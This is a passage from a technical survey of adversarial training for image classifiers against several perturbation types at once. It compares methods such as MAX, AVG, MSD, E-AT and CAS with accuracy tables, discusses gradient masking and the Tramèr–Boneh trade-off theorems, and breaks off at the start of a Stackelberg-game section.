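All three candidate moves use the same gradient, so T steps of MSD need T gradients per picture, plus some extra loss evaluations to choose among the moves. T steps of MAX or AVG in each ball need 3T gradients. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, timed several versions on one graphics processor. All rows below are for CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.031 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

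| Procedure | Attack steps | Training time (minutes) | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 50 | 4,217 | 40.4% |
| AVG | 10 | 956 | 38.9% |
| AVG | 5 | 489 | 33.7% |
| MSD | 50 | 1,693 | 47.0% |
| MSD | 30 | 978 | 44.9% |
| MSD | 10 | 342 | 33.3% |
| MSD | 5 | 185 | 12.6% |
| ℓ∞ attacks only | – | 177 | 15.7% |

With 50 steps, MSD took 40% as long as AVG and gave a more robust model. But with only five steps, it did worse than training against ℓ∞ attacks alone, which took about the same time.

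Patil and colleagues also propose a much faster method that uses no ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks to train the weights. It adds random noise to the input, adjusts the noise's strength for each number in the input during training, and averages the model's predictions over several noise draws. Combined with TRADES, a variant of ℓ∞ adversarial training, it raised union accuracy from 21.4% to 40.8% in 280 minutes, matching 50-step AVG in about a fifteenth of the time. The test attacks also averaged over noise draws, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker ignoring the noise.

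### The 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10

Maini and colleagues used each procedure to train ResNet-18 networks, which are common and fairly small image classifiers. They tested every network on 1,000 images with 15 attacks, some of which need no gradients, and restarted most attacks ten times from random points. In the table, P∞ networks were trained against only the ℓ∞ ball, and P2 networks against only the ℓ2 ball.

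| | P∞ | P2 | MAX | AVG | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.3% | 90.2% | 81.0% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, radius 0.03 | 50.7% | 28.3% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks, radius 0.5 | 57.3% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| ℓ1 attacks, radius 12 | 16.0% | 46.6% | 39.4% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Union accuracy | 15.6% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

MSD's union accuracy was 6.4 points higher than AVG's and 12.1 points higher than MAX's. With 1,000 test images, each union accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large. AVG's clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher than MSD's, which would matter to a defender with many benign users.

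Surprisingly, MAX had the lowest union accuracy of the three methods, even though it targets the union objective. It also had the lowest mean accuracy over the three kinds of attack (48.7%, compared with 53.8% for AVG and 55.1% for MSD) and the lowest accuracy against its own most damaging attack type.

This can happen when a weak attack makes MAX train on the wrong copy of a picture. Suppose the worst ℓ1 change to a picture would give a loss of 2.0, but the ℓ1 attack used in training only finds a change with a loss of 0.8. If the ℓ∞ attack finds a loss of 1.2, MAX trains on the ℓ∞ copy and does nothing about the larger ℓ1 weakness. AVG trains on the ℓ1 copy every time, whichever attack finds the higher loss, so the model gets at least some ℓ1 protection. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the gap between MAX and AVG was largest under ℓ1 attacks.

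So it can be better to optimize the wrong objective fairly well than the right one badly. Whether AVG beats MAX seems to depend on the details of the experiment. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues found that MAX beat AVG. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later retrained all three procedures on both datasets in *Cooperation or Competition*, and on each, the order of MAX and AVG was the reverse of the earlier result.

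| Experiment | MAX | AVG | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh | 52.4% | 49.9% | – |
| MNIST, Maini and colleagues | 42.1% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, *Cooperation or Competition* | 21.2% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, *Cooperation or Competition* | 37.6% | 36.6% | 41.6% |

The MNIST rows all use radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, and the CIFAR-10 rows use 0.03, 0.5 and 12. The attacks used in the tests differ, which affects the scores. The MSD network that scored 58.4% on MNIST scored 65.2% when Maini and colleagues tested it with fewer attacks and no restarts, to match the evaluation by Tramèr and Boneh. Only comparisons within a row are therefore reliable. MSD came first in every row that includes it.

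### Gradient masking on MNIST

Some of the trouble on MNIST comes from *gradient masking*, where a network withstands gradient attacks only because its gradients don't help the attack find the input changes that would cause errors.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the effect to *threshold filters* in the first layer of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Up to scale, a threshold filter computes

$$z = \max(0,\; x - 0.3)$$

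from a pixel value x. Most pixels in an MNIST picture are black, with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, which leaves z at 0, so the filter really does block ℓ∞ noise on those pixels.

An ℓ1 attacker with radius 10 can turn ten black pixels completely white, which raises z from 0 to 0.7 at each of them. But the slope of z is zero everywhere below 0.3, so the gradient at a black pixel doesn't show that a large enough increase would raise z, and a gradient attack changes other pixels instead.

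Attacks that don't use gradients can expose the weakness. The network that Maini and colleagues trained on MNIST against ℓ∞ attacks kept 61.8% accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ1 attack but 5.3% under the pointwise attack, which uses only the network's decisions. The gap was smaller for AVG, at 66.5% and 45.4%. MSD had almost the same accuracy under both attacks, at 70.4% and 70.7%.

Masking is a particular problem because training can favor it. Tramèr and Boneh found that their ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks they had trained against those attacks. Training minimized the loss it computed from these attacks, but that loss was a poor guide to what a better attack would achieve. Adding the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls to training didn't fix this, since the MAX and AVG networks also learned thresholds.

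Threshold filters are probably not the whole explanation. Maini and colleagues often saw them in networks that failed against gradient-free attacks, but found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and a network's robustness. Similar failures occur on CIFAR-10, where few pixels are exactly black. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on an ℓ1 gradient attack kept 69.1% accuracy under that attack but 8.4% under the pointwise attack.

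### Radii and step sizes as hidden weights

AVG weights every attack equally, but the defender also chooses how strong each attack is during training. Enlarging an attack's ball increases the loss on the image it perturbs, and usually that image's influence on the model's parameters. This is similar to giving that type of attacker a larger share of the prior.

Maini and colleagues got good results from the two older procedures, MAX and AVG, after a good deal of manual rebalancing. On CIFAR-10, they trained both with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 and tested them at 0.5. On MNIST, they trained AVG with an ℓ1 radius of 12 and tested it at 10. For MAX, they also ran the ℓ1 attack from more starting points and stopped training after the fourth pass through the data, because further training favored ℓ∞ robustness.

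In MSD, the step sizes play this role. To first order, a step of size α raises the loss by α times a norm of the gradient: the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ step, and the largest entry for an ℓ1 step. Suppose m of the gradient's entries have the same size c and the rest are zero. With the CIFAR-10 step sizes of 0.003 for ℓ∞ and 1.0 for ℓ1, the predicted increases are

$$\text{ℓ∞ step: } 0.003\,m\,c \qquad\qquad \text{ℓ1 step: } 1.0\,c$$

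MSD picks the ℓ∞ step if the gradient is spread over more than 333 numbers, and the ℓ1 step if it is more concentrated. It never picks the ℓ2 step, which has size 0.02, for a gradient of this shape. If the defender doubles the ℓ∞ step size, which the union objective does not determine, the crossover falls to 167 numbers and MSD will train on ℓ∞ changes more often.

MSD was at least easier to tune than MAX or AVG. In the MNIST search over step sizes, about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy on a quick test, while only 10% of MAX runs exceeded 40% accuracy. Maini and colleagues found AVG even more sensitive.

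### Adapting the weights during training

Instead of tuning by hand, a defender can let the balance between attacks change as training proceeds. The min-max weighting scheme from 2019, with its penalty γ on unequal weights, runs from MAX at small γ to AVG at large γ. With K attacks, losses L_k and mean loss L̄, its weights have a simple formula as long as none of them comes out negative:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{L_k - \bar{L}}{\gamma}$$

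For losses of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 and a γ of 1.8, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An intermediate γ like this one gives the most weight to the attack with the highest loss but still gives some to the others, which should limit the harm when one of the attacks underperforms.

*Cooperation or Competition* analyzes theoretically what can go wrong at the MAX end. It treats each attack as a player bargaining over the direction of the next update, and defines *player domination* as when one player decides every update. For a linear classifier on a simple artificial dataset, the paper proves that the ℓ∞ player can dominate MAX and MSD even when its ball is much smaller than the others.

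The paper also proves that training then fails to converge. This can happen when a feature is weakly positive for one class and weakly negative for the other, and the attacker can shift it by more than its average size.

1. The classifier starts with a positive weight on the feature.
2. The attacker shifts the feature so far that it now points to the wrong class.
3. Retrained on the attacked data, the classifier switches to a negative weight.
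4. Against a negative weight, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, so it points to the right class again. The classifier switches back, and the cycle repeats.

It's less clear that this explains the behavior of neural networks. Ordinary adversarial training against a single ball is an extreme case of domination, and it works reasonably well in practice. The proof also assumes that the classifier retrains fully against each set of attacked data, whereas a network takes many small steps and faces new attacks after each one.

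The proposed remedy, AdaptiveBudget, changes the radii rather than the weights. For each batch of pictures, it measures the size of the gradient under each attack, then multiplies each attack's radius by the ratio of its gradient size to the middle one. If the gradients have sizes 6, 4 and 2, it multiplies the radii by 1.5, 1 and 0.5. This makes the dominant attack stronger at first, on the theory that the model will then learn to handle it and its gradient will shrink.

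On CIFAR-10, the best version of AdaptiveBudget raised union accuracy from 37.6% to 42.9% for MAX, from 36.6% to 42.5% for AVG and from 41.6% to 43.4% for MSD. The three procedures finished within a point of each other, which suggests that much of the difference between them came from poorly balanced attacks. But on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, MSD gained only half a point and AVG remained two points behind it.

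All of these methods run every attack on every picture, which takes a lot of compute when there are many attacks. A defender can instead draw one attack at random for each update, which takes about as much compute as training against a single attack. If the defender draws attack k with its prior probability π_k, the average update follows the gradient of the prior-weighted objective. Under the 80-10-10 prior from the earlier example, the defender would use the noise attack in 80% of updates.

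*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAS, a method for choosing which attack to train on. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. An attack gets a higher score if recent training on it quickly reduced the loss under that attack, or if the losses under other attacks fell while it was in use. Rarely used attacks get a bonus so that the method keeps trying them.

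The experiments covered 21 attacks, including the three norm balls, fog, snow and image compression. On CIFAR-10, each norm ball had a weight of 6 and each of the other 18 attacks had a weight of 1, so norm-bounded attacks made up half of the total weight. On a dataset of street-view house numbers, the large weights went to snow, blur and fog. These weights amount to a prior over attacker types, though they come from imagined scenarios and not from data on real attackers.

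| | Weighted accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Weighted accuracy, house numbers | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 51.5% | 56.3% | 47,241 |
| Random sampling | 51.4% | 55.9% | 2,387 |
| CAS | 51.8% | 57.8% | 2,408 |

Sampling cut the time by about 95% with almost no loss of accuracy. The bandit part contributed much less. Its gain over plain random sampling on CIFAR-10 is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, although its gain of nearly two points on house numbers looks more reliable. The table reports average accuracy, which is a natural measure for a defender with a prior, but it doesn't report union accuracy.

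### Later methods and their scores

Croce and Hein's fine-tuning method, E-AT, starts from a network that is already robust to one norm and trains it briefly against several. It uses one attack at a time and more often picks the attacks that the network currently handles worst. This pushes training toward the worst-type objective, much as the procedure for finding a least favorable prior shifts weight toward the most damaging type.

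E-AT trains only on the two extreme norms, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and relies on geometry for ℓ2. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls don't cover the ℓ2 ball between them, but a linear classifier that resists both also resists every weighted average of an ℓ1 change and an ℓ∞ change. These averages include all changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

which is 0.61 for radii of 12 and 8/255, more than the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide. An MNIST experiment by Maini and colleagues fits it, however: when they removed the ℓ2 ball from MSD training, accuracy under an ℓ2 gradient attack fell by only 2 points.

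RAMP, by Jiang and Singh (2024), trains a network to give similar class scores to copies of a picture attacked under different norms. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that discourages correlations among the network's weights. The penalty isn't specific to multiple attacks, but they combined it with RAMP and compared the result with three other methods. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 are 2/255, 0.5 and 12 in setting A, and 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in setting B.

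| | Clean, A | Union, A | Clean, B | Union, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2% | 55.4% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| Method of Tramèr and Boneh | 85.6% | 56.4% | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| RAMP | 86.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% | 37.1% |
| RAMP with S2O | 87.1% | 59.9% | 74.9% | 37.5% |

Setting B gives the attacker larger balls, so its lower scores don't mean the networks are worse. Neither setting uses the radii behind MSD's 47.0%, so the three figures can't show how much the field has improved since 2020.

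RAMP with S2O has the highest union accuracy in each setting, but it leads plain RAMP by only 0.8 and 0.4 points, and without repeated runs it is hard to rule out chance. E-AT does well in setting A but badly in setting B, where its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks is only 25.5%. This may be because setting B's ℓ2 radius of 1.5 is far beyond the 0.61 that the linear argument covers.

Every method's union accuracy equals its ℓ1 accuracy in setting A and is within 0.1 points of its ℓ2 accuracy in setting B. A single attack type therefore accounts for nearly all the failures in each setting, and the union and worst-type objectives are almost the same. The radii determine which type that is, so changing them may also change which method looks best.

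These scores are probably well below the best achievable, because ResNet-18 is small. Against ℓ∞ attacks alone, at radius 8/255, Jin and colleagues report 52.4% for their best ResNet-18 and 61.4% for a larger network that also trained on a million generated pictures. The noise method of Patil and colleagues also helps on ImageNet, which has more and much larger photographs. There it raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 12.6% to 32.4%, at radii of 2/255, 2 and 72.

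Published "union" figures are sometimes averages over attack types. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network for each norm and repeatedly merges their weights into one. Its best CIFAR-10 network has a "union" score of 60.7%, the average of 53.3% under ℓ∞ attacks and 68.1% under ℓ2 attacks. Union accuracy usually means the share of images classified correctly under every attack, which for this network can be at most 53.3%, even without ℓ1 attacks.

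Every score in this section also depends on the attacks in the test, and a stronger attack could lower it. *Certified training* aims to avoid this by producing networks for which a separate computation can prove that no change in a given set alters the prediction. Croce and Hein's 2019 method does this for every ℓp norm with p of at least 1. It uses the same geometry as E-AT, since the networks they study are exactly linear in a region around each picture. However, Tramèr and Boneh noted in 2019 that certified accuracy was much lower than the accuracy adversarial training achieves in tests, and they expected the gap to grow with several perturbation sets.

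## How robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

A network trained against several attacks usually resists each of them less well than a network trained against that attack alone. Better training might close the gap, or the data might make some loss unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that some loss can be unavoidable by constructing an artificial dataset on which no classifier does well against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. It is much less certain that this explains the losses on photographs.

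### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the artificial dataset has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature, x₀, usually equals the label. Each weak feature is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one label and slightly below zero for the other.

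With α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. Suppose p₀ is 0.95, so that x₀ alone gives the right label 95% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.04 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes them all look like the other class. The same attacker can move x₀ only from 1 to 0.96. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 can move x₀ from 1 to −1, but it can lower the sum of the weak features by only 2, and cancelling that sum would take a reduction of about 200.

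A classifier that uses only one source of information therefore does very well against one attacker and very badly against the other.

| Accuracy of a classifier that uses | No attack | ℓ∞, radius 0.04 | ℓ1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

### Why no classifier resists both

One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two sources. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules this out. If R∞ and R₁ are a classifier's error rates under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2η and ℓ1 attacks of radius 2, then for every classifier

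$$\tfrac12\,(R_\infty + R_1)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first has the label +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker reverses its weak features, so its strong feature looks like class +1 and its weak features look like class −1. The second has the label −1, and the ℓ1 attacker reverses its strong feature, x₀, which produces the same pattern. The two inputs have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, although their correct labels differ.

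Let q be the share of such inputs that the classifier labels +1, and let q′ be the share it labels +1 when x₀ looks like class −1 and the weak features look like class +1. Its accuracies are then

$$\text{under the ℓ∞ attack: } \tfrac12(1+q-q') \qquad\quad \text{under the ℓ1 attack: } \tfrac12(1+q'-q)$$

These always add up to 1, so any accuracy gained under one attack is lost under the other. Since the attackers may have more damaging options, the average error is at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers +1 has an average error of exactly 1/2.

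The worst-type and union errors are at least as high as the average, so they can't fall below 50% either. A defender with an unequal prior can do better. If 90% of attackers use ℓ∞ noise, the classifier that uses only x₀ has an expected error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%. Equal weights are the least favorable prior here, because always answering +1 has 50% error under any prior.

The result also depends on the radii. If the ℓ1 radius were 0.9, the attacker could lower x₀ from 1 only to 0.1, and the classifier that reads x₀ would keep its 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh describe other settings of the same dataset in which only a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks.

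The argument extends to other pairs of norms with 1/p + 1/q = 1, such as ℓ1.5 and ℓ3. The ℓ2 norm is its own partner and doesn't separate the two kinds of feature in this way, because reversing x₀ takes an ℓ2 change of 2, while reversing the weak features takes a change of 2α = 4, however many there are.

### Noise against rotations

Theorem 2 gives a similar result for ℓ∞ noise paired with rotations and small shifts. It arranges the features in a grid, like pixels, and lets x₀ vary normally around the label with a standard deviation of 1/α. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving the picture matters only because it moves x₀ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The average error under the two attacks is then at least

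$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

A classifier that looks for x₀ in its usual place fails when the attacker moves it. Finding x₀ again is hard because the weak features, with a standard deviation of 1, often have values near 1 too. If the classifier ignores all N positions, it has to rely on the remaining weak features, which ℓ∞ noise reverses.

Moving x₀ leaves a faint statistical trace, which becomes harder to detect as N grows, so the impossibility is only approximate. The formula also leaves out a constant, so we can't use it to calculate how close to 1/2 the error must be when N is 49.

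### From the artificial dataset to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation sets *mutually exclusive* if every classifier has an average error of at least 1/|C| against them, where |C| is the number of classes. This threshold equals the error rate of random guessing only when there are two classes. With ten classes, the threshold is 10% but guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so 1 − 1/|C|, the error rate of guessing, would express the idea better. In the 2026 study that introduced CAS, Wang and colleagues use the term more loosely for attacks where improving robustness to one inevitably reduces robustness to the other.

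The theorems may not apply directly to photographs. In the proof of Theorem 1, the attacks make inputs from different classes statistically identical, so nobody could tell the classes apart. But people can still recognize a cat after either kind of attack at the usual radii, which suggests that enough information survives for a single classifier to resist both.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their dataset is much simpler than real data, but they hypothesize that current networks learn superficial patterns that share some of the dataset's properties. If so, the trade-off on photographs would depend on which patterns a network learns, and a network that learned better ones could avoid some of the trade-off.

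### The cost on CIFAR-10

They measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with wide ResNets, which are larger than the ResNet-18 networks in most of the experiments above. The radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, both smaller than usual, so the accuracies are relatively high.

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
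| Both, AVG | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no trade-off, one network could match both specialists, with 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. Its average accuracy would be 68.6%, and its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%. The MAX network's average accuracy was 64.1%, which is 4.5 points lower, and its union accuracy was 61.1%, which is 5.1 points below that maximum. With 1,000 test pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

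This loss of robustness is real, but far smaller than the one in Theorem 1. On the artificial dataset, a classifier with 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks could have at most 33.8% under ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 specialist on CIFAR-10 had 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, without any training against ℓ∞ noise.

Results were similar for ℓ∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. MAX reached 65.7% union accuracy, compared with a possible 71.0%. The gap was a little larger for the same pair of attacks on MNIST, where union accuracy was 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%.

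The rotation experiment also includes a clear case of lost accuracy that the data did not make unavoidable. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels along its edges, so a defender could send pictures with these pixels to the rotation specialist and all others to the noise specialist. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would achieve the best possible average accuracy, though not necessarily the best union accuracy. AVG training is meant to maximize average accuracy, but it didn't find a solution this good.

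### Failures on the same pictures

The MAX network's union accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks was only 3.0 points below its average accuracy. For two attacks, this gap is always half the share of pictures that withstand exactly one of them, so the share here is 6.0%. The individual accuracies give the full breakdown:

| | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Withstands both attacks | 61.1% |
| Withstands only ℓ∞ | 4.6% |
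| Withstands only ℓ1 | 1.4% |
| Withstands neither | 32.9% |

If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, union accuracy would be 65.7% × 62.5%, or about 41%. The actual figure is 20 points higher because the attacks mostly fool the network on the same pictures. Some pictures seem easier to classify robustly than others under either attack.

An attacker who can switch between the two methods therefore gains little. The worst single type causes a 37.5% error rate, and switching raises it to 38.9%, so the worst-type and union objectives have nearly the same value for this network. With noise and rotations, average accuracy was 6.7 points higher than union accuracy, which means that 13.4% of pictures withstood exactly one attack, so failures overlapped less.

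Measuring the trade-off requires comparing the jointly trained model with the specialists. The gap between union and average accuracy can be small even when the trade-off is large, because joint training could lower robustness to both attacks on the same pictures without changing the gap.

### A trade-off matrix for many attacks

Wang and colleagues looked for conflicts among a much wider range of attacks, and published a matrix covering 11 of the 21 they studied, including the three norm balls. They took a small CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuned it on one attack after another for three passes through the data each, and recorded how its accuracy under all 11 attacks changed at each step.

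The effects were asymmetric. Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.7 points, but training on ℓ2 attacks lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 10.5 points. Training on the Wood attack did the most harm, lowering accuracy by an average of about 11 points across the 11 attacks, followed by JPEG compression at 9 points. The changes in the matrix add up to about −158 points, an average loss of 1.3 points per entry.

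These numbers depend on the order of training, because each step started from the network that the previous step had produced, so they don't measure fixed trade-offs between attacks. Training on Gabor noise, a kind of striped pattern, raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 26 points, probably mostly by restoring robustness that earlier steps had destroyed. Training on the pixel attack even reduced accuracy under that same attack, which a conflict between two attacks can't explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that three passes were too few for training to stabilize.

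Their theoretical explanation also concerns training. Suppose fine-tuning on a new attack changes the weights by Δθ. Let ψ be the angle between the gradient of the average loss over the old and new attacks and the gradient of the loss under the new attack alone. To a second-order approximation, the average loss is sure to fall if ψ is less than 90° and

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \;<\; \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

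where λ_max measures how sharply the average loss curves. If the gradient has length 1, ψ is 60° and λ_max is 10, the weights can safely move by up to 0.1. Beyond that, a network may lose its earlier robustness simply because it has moved too far, even if other weights would resist both attacks.

Training on the attacks together avoided much of the conflict. AVG fine-tuning on all 21 attacks raised average accuracy under the three norm-bounded attacks from 31.1% to 53.5%, and under the other 18 from 35.9% to 49.5%. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose, from 82.9% to 84.6%.

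### Recent evaluations across norms

Most public robust models come from training against a single norm, and two 2026 evaluations measured how they do under others. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard of RobustBench. Their accuracy fell by an average of 12.3 points when averaged over several norms, and by 23.5 points under the worst norm. (The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but that gap is 11.2 points.)

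The true fall is probably larger, because Talluri used only one ℓ1 attack, with radii of up to 10. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of attacks on 30 defenses, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. Excluding one model that failed under every norm, its 11 ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models scored between 51% and 68% under ℓ∞ attacks but between 4% and 15% under ℓ1 attacks at radius 12, an average fall of 51 points.

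The CIFAR-10 networks in this table include two ResNet-18s from the same earlier paper, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks.

| Trained against | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (best under ℓ∞) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
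| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 attacks has 13.4 points less accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than its counterpart, but 39.2 points more under ℓ1 attacks. That is a very good tradeoff for a defender concerned about all three norms. It is also more accurate under attacks in every norm than the older network in the last row, even though Maini and colleagues trained that network against all three.

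Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defenses without fixing a radius. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that caused a mistake, which showed how accuracy fell as the allowed change grew. They then compared each model with a hypothetical one that was as robust on each picture as the pool's best model for that picture. The model ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ came 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. The ℓ1-trained model came first under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ∞.

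On ImageNet, the norm used in training explained much less. All ten models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, yet their accuracy under ℓ1 attacks of radius 40 ranged from 1.9% to 40.7%. Two of them had nearly the same ℓ∞ accuracy, 45.3% and 46.1%, but scored 8.1% and 36.1% under ℓ1. The three models from one research group took the top three places under ℓ∞ and ranked among the top four under every other norm. Some differences in architecture, data or training evidently improve robustness to several norms at once, though this comparison can't separate their effects.

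### Training method, model size and data

If the data forces a trade-off, every network faces it, regardless of size or training. The other possible causes leave room for improvement: the training method may miss a good solution, the network may be too small to represent one, or the training set may contain too few examples to reveal one.

The best evidence for a persistent trade-off comes from trying several training methods on the same network. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 for three passes through CIFAR-10 with five methods, including MAX, AVG, MSD and E-AT. Union accuracy rose from 7.7% to between 40.6% and 42.6%, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell by between 2.9 and 4.8 points. Because ℓ∞ accuracy fell with all five, the loss is unlikely to be specific to one method. It could still come from the small network, the short training or the limited data.

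Larger networks get higher union accuracy. With E-AT, a much larger network exceeded 51%, compared with 42.2% for the ResNet-18. Size was not the only difference, because the larger network had started as one of the most ℓ∞-robust networks then available. Higher union accuracy also doesn't prove that the trade-off is smaller, because larger networks trained against a single attack are more robust too.

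Zhang and Wang improved robustness to all three norms together with several expert networks and a router that controls how they are used for each picture. Compared with the best older method they tested, union accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.5% to 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Clean accuracy also improved. The older methods had therefore not reached a limit set by the data, at least on these datasets.

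More data may help for a similar reason. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they had enough capacity to fit it. They may have memorized pictures because they failed to find features that resist both attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that larger training sets reduced both clean and robust error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when networks were trained against all three norms. The trade-off itself would narrow only if joint networks also caught up with specialists trained on the same additional data.

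A defender can choose how to divide the loss of robustness among attacks. Wang and colleagues varied the weight of each norm-bounded attack in CAS training on CIFAR-10 and kept the other 18 attacks at a weight of 1.

| Weight of each norm-bounded attack | Accuracy under norm-bounded attacks | Accuracy under the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 52.9% | 50.7% |
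| 12 | 53.2% | 49.2% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 gained 2.2 points under norm-bounded attacks and lost less than half a point under the others. Raising it from 3 to 12 gained only another 0.6 points, about as much as the results vary between repeated runs, and lost 3.3 points under the others. A defender who is unsure how common norm-bounded attacks are would lose little by choosing a weight of 3, even if 12 were the right weight for their true share.

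## Computing a defense from a prior over attackers

Weighting the attacks used in training, as CAS does, means assuming that every attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. In a general Bayesian Stackelberg game, each type has its own payoffs, so the defender can plan around what each type wants, but finding the best defense is much harder. Most of the work on this problem comes from physical security, so the examples below involve guards and robbers.

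### The best commitment against one follower

In the earlier payoff table from Paruchuri and colleagues, the leader gets 3.5 by committing to a fair coin toss between rows a and b, but it can do slightly better.

Let x be the probability that the leader plays a. The follower gets 1 from c if the leader plays a, and 2 from d if the leader plays b. It therefore expects x from c and 2(1 − x) from d, and plays d as long as x is at most 2/3. Up to that point, the leader gets 4 from a and 3 from b, for an average payoff of

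$$4x + 3(1-x) = 3 + x$$

which is highest at x = 2/3, where the leader gets about 3.67. If x is any larger, the follower switches to c and the leader gets at most 2.

The follower is indifferent between c and d when x is exactly 2/3. The usual convention is that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor, which guarantees that a best commitment exists. A leader who doesn't want to rely on this convention can choose x = 0.66 and still get 3.66.

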